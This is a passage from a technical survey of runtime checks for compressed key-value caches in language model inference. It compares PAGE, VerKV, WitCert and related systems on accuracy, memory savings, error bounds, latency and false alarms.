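The support for this rule is mainly empirical, since the theoretical argument needs conditions about three times stronger than those Kumar and Mishra observed.

The gate helped most clearly on a RULER task in which the model has to find one exact value among many similar ones. SnapKV alone turned 75% of the correct answers on this task into wrong ones, compared with 2.6% for SnapKV with the gate. With Mistral-7B and 6.25% of the cache retained, accuracy fell from 99% to zero without the gate and to 89% with it. The gate kept the full cache for 90 of the 100 prompts, and eviction caused the model to answer the other 10 incorrectly.

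Averaged over four models and four eviction methods, the PAGE gate raised accuracy by 22.9 points. Excluding one task, the gain was 4.5 points, and it was zero in half of the 16 model-method combinations because PAGE evicted on every remaining prompt. A rule that kept the full cache only for that task would have gained 20.1 points. There is also some evidence from more realistic text, as the gate raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on a code-completion task by 14.6 points.

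Keeping the full cache for some prompts uses up much of the memory saving. If PAGE evicts on a share p of prompts and keeps a sixteenth of the cache for those, the average compression is

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/16}.$$

With p at 75%, the saving is 3.4 times instead of 16. Kumar and Mishra measured 1.8 to 3.4 times. The saving nearly disappears when a server processes 16 prompts together and has to reserve the same amount of memory for each. If each prompt independently has a 75% chance of eviction, the chance that none of the 16 needs the full cache is 1%.

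PAGE makes errors in both directions. On a LongBench task that involves counting passages, it kept the full cache for every prompt although eviction was safe, which wasted memory but did no harm. On an easier version of the RULER retrieval task, the average drop in agreement was 0.122, well above the threshold of 0.07, so PAGE tended to evict although eviction was harmful. The threshold also failed on Qwen3 and didn't transfer reliably to Llama 3.1. Kumar and Mishra recommend recalibrating it for each model on about 100 unlabeled prompts.

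### VerKV and the error estimate at each step

A method that keeps a full copy of the cache can later correct its choice of which tokens to hold on the GPU. *Verify Before You Fetch* (Kumar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes VerKV, which keeps a random sample of the cache on the GPU and the full cache in host memory. Tokens that an existing eviction method rates as important are more likely to be sampled, and some are always kept. The GPU also holds a "sketch", a rough 2-bit copy of a quarter of each key's components, which is 1.76% of the size of the full cache.

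VerKV estimates the error in the denominator of the attention formula,

$$Z=\sum_i w_i,\qquad w_i=e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}.$$

A token that had a 25% chance of selection counts four times if it is in the sample, which makes the estimated sum Ẑ correct on average. The aim is

$$\Pr\left(\frac{|\hat Z-Z|}{Z}>\epsilon\right)\le\delta,$$

with a tolerance ε of 5% and a failure probability δ of 10% by default. Let r_i be the chance that token i is in the sample. Leaving out an adjustment that reduces the variance, the error estimate is

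$$\hat\epsilon=\frac{1}{Z}\left(\frac{b\ell}{3}+\sqrt{\left(\frac{b\ell}{3}\right)^2+2V\ell}\right),\qquad V=\sum_i w_i^2\,\frac{1-r_i}{r_i},\qquad \ell=\ln\frac{2}{\delta},$$

where b is the most that any one token can move the sum away from its average. If the estimate is below the tolerance, VerKV uses what is on the GPU. Otherwise, it fetches the tokens that reduce the estimate most until it is low enough.

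The table shows results on 18 tasks with prompts of 32K and 128K tokens. Quality is a percentage of the full-cache score, and the last column is the share of the full cache transferred for each generated token. Fast KVzip is an eviction method and fetches nothing.

| Model | Reduction in GPU cache | Fast KVzip quality | VerKV quality | VerKV fetched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8× | 65.0% | 100.1% | 2.6% |
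| Qwen3-4B | 32× | 8.0% | 94.6% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8× | 16.8% | 90.6% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32× | 10.7% | 84.6% | 6.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 8× | 64.3% | 98.2% | 9.6% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 32× | 11.9% | 79.6% | 22.6% |

On average, fetching clearly prevents most of the collapse, though a fifth of the quality is still missing in the worst case.

Kumar and colleagues report that the error stayed within the tolerance in 99.3% to 99.8% of attention calculations when VerKV used a perfect sketch, meaning that it had the exact weight of every token, including those not on the GPU. With the real 2-bit sketch, VerKV missed the 10% failure target at tolerances of 1%, 5% and 10%, and met it only at 30%. The system doesn't achieve its stated guarantee at the default setting. Even if it did, about 100 attention calculations per token could exceed the tolerance in a model such as Llama-3.1-8B, which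 makes 1,024 per token (32 layers with 32 heads each).

The denominator can also be right when the content is wrong. In the supply contract from earlier, suppose the old clause and the amendment are one token each. In one head, each gets 1% of the attention and has a 50% chance of being sampled, while all other tokens are certain to be kept. The estimated error is then 4.6%, so VerKV fetches nothing. If the sample includes the old clause but not the amendment, the old clause counts double. This makes the denominator exactly right, but the head has lost the new date. Another head may still have it. Kumar and colleagues note that a similar test could cover the numerator, which contains the values, but they implemented only the denominator test.

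### WitCert and bounds for a quantized cache

Quantization allows a different check because every token still has a key, and the system can compare it with the original before discarding the original. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WitCert*, split each key's rounding error into 16 bands and store the size of the error in each band. This adds 12.5% of the size of a 16-bit key. When a query arrives, the stored sizes give an upper limit c_i on how far rounding can have shifted token i's match score. If p̃_i is the token's attention weight with the compressed cache, the total variation between the exact and compressed weights is at most

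$$\frac{1}{2}\left(A^2-1\right),\qquad A=\sum_i \tilde p_i\,e^{c_i}.$$

If every c_i is 0.1, at most 11% of the attention can have moved to other tokens. This bound rises to 86% when every c_i is 0.5, and at 1.0 it exceeds 100%, so it provides no information. For 4-bit caches, the bound was over 1,000 times too loose, so it is useful mainly at 8 bits. It doesn't apply to eviction, because a deleted token has no compressed key to compare.

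When the bound exceeds a threshold, WitCert can restore the affected entries from a full-precision copy. Wei and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on 150 RULER prompts of about 4,096 tokens. The uncompressed model scored 79.3 on these prompts.

| KV cache | Score without restoring | Score with restoring | Data restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8, converted without scaling | 22.8 | 79.7 | 26.1 GiB |
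| KIVI, 2-bit | 73.7 | 79.3 | 30.5 GiB |
| 8-bit integers | 78.7 | 79.3 | 7.7 GiB |

The recovery is less surprising given how much data WitCert restored. The complete 16-bit cache for all 150 prompts would take about 33 GiB, and WitCert restored roughly 80% of it for FP8 and over 90% for KIVI. It also restored almost a quarter for the 8-bit integers, which had lost almost nothing. The FP8 and 8-bit integer tests used a threshold of 5, but total variation can't exceed 1, so in those tests the number can only be used to rank risk and provides no guarantee.

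Wei and colleagues also developed a tighter bound for 8-bit caches, which requires adding known random noise before rounding. On three models of 6 to 7 billion parameters, it certified 54% to 81% of generation steps at a limit of 0.2. The bound holds only with high probability, and its proof assumes that queries don't depend on the random rounding errors. That assumption is false once the model generates from its own output, but the bound still held in all 1,000 generation runs they checked. VerKV's proof similarly assumes that queries don't depend on its random sample.

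*Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (Calver, 2026) describes a system that can always fall back to exact attention. The system keeps 8-bit keys and 4-bit values on the GPU and the 16-bit originals in host memory. If a check fails, it can use exact keys for more of the text, use exact values, recalculate one attention head, or recalculate the whole layer from the originals. Calver states that this limits or removes the error in each attention calculation but doesn't guarantee that the model's answer is correct.

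### Latency and memory in reserve

| Method | When it checks | Response to high risk | Memory in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFreeKV | Once, after prefill | Keeps more tokens | GPU space for up to the full cache |
| CompilerKV | Once, after prefill | Keeps more tokens, up to a maximum | None beyond the maximum |
| PAGE | Once, after prefill | Keeps the full cache | GPU space for the full cache |
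| VerKV | At every step | Fetches tokens | Full cache in host memory |
| WitCert with restoring | At every step | Restores exact entries | Full cache in host memory |
| Calver's system | At every step | Uses exact entries, then exact attention | Full cache in host memory |

A single check usually takes little time. PAGE's check took 17 milliseconds on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 89 milliseconds on Mistral-7B, for prompts of about 4,000 tokens. But it requires the attention weights of each head, which the fastest attention software doesn't produce.

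Checking at every step takes more time. VerKV took 36.6 milliseconds per token even with a tolerance so loose that it fetched almost nothing, compared with 5.8 for ordinary attention with the whole cache on the GPU. But with a sixteenth of the cache on the GPU, VerKV generated text 1.6 times as fast as a system that transferred the full cache from host memory for every token. It therefore makes sense mainly when the cache doesn't fit on the GPU.

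WitCert's 8-bit cache held 1.88 times as many tokens in the same GPU memory, but the system generated 18% to 25% fewer tokens per second, and 57% fewer when handling many short requests at once. These figures don't include the work of restoring entries. In a version that kept the GPU cache quantized after each repair, the same entries triggered the check again at later steps, and the median request transferred 2.8 GiB.

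The backup also needs testing. In Wei and colleagues' first test of that version, the score fell to 2.0 because the software had never filled the backup, so each "repair" replaced the cache with zeros. An earlier test had passed because it checked only that the program didn't crash and that data moved. After they fixed the fault, the score was 78.8.

When failures are rare, most warnings will be false alarms. Suppose compression would break 10 of 1,000 requests, and a check flags 90% of those along with 10% of the harmless ones. It catches 9 failures but also raises 99 false alarms. A stricter threshold would flag fewer requests and use less reserve memory, but it would miss more failures. An operator may accept many false alarms on payments, where a mistake is expensive, but only a few on summaries.

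### From attention error to a wrong answer

A runtime bound applies to the current request, unlike a certificate from calibration data, but it covers only the attention calculations, not the quality of the answer. Later calculations can remove even a large attention error before it affects the answer. Wei and colleagues applied 2-bit KIVI to one layer of a 28-layer model at a time and found no loss of accuracy on a small retrieval test, whichever layer they chose. When they applied it to all layers, more than a fifth of the attention moved in 21.9% of the steps, but the model still answered 95.8% of the prompts correctly. A monitor that rejected every such step would raise many false alarms.

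A small error can also do serious damage if the model is close to choosing a different token. *RoCoKV* (2026) compared approximate and exact selection of cache entries while a model solved competition mathematics problems. The rate at which the approximation changed the next token rose from 1.4% to 65% as the model became less certain. The same attention error may therefore be harmless in the middle of a common phrase but change a payment amount or turn a refusal into compliance elsewhere. Ruling that out would require a bound on the error's effect after all the layers, and the bound would have to be smaller than the chosen token's lead over the runner-up. Wei and colleagues list a bound that combines layers as an open problem.

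Attention error still has some value as a warning. *Error Certificates for KV-Cache Eviction via Randomized Design* (2026) tested an error estimate for random eviction on four models and four retrieval tasks. In a random pair of one failed and one successful request, the failed request had the higher estimated error 84% of the time on average. Overall, 57.5% of the answers were wrong, compared with 22.9% among the 30% of requests with the lowest estimated error. An error rate of 22.9% is far too high for a system that acts on the answers without further checks.

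Even a correct warning can come too late. Using exact attention at the current step doesn't change the words the model has already written, and the query may contain errors from earlier layers. If the model has written the first digits of a wrong amount in a payment call, the system has to discard them and generate the call again before another program makes the payment.

The main tests of VerKV, PAGE and WitCert used retrieval and question answering, not refusals or tool calls. An operator who relies on one of these monitors for refusals or tool calls would have to choose its threshold by counting harmful flips on those kinds of requests. The count has to include runs with the monitor and its fallback switched on, because the fallback changes which requests fail.
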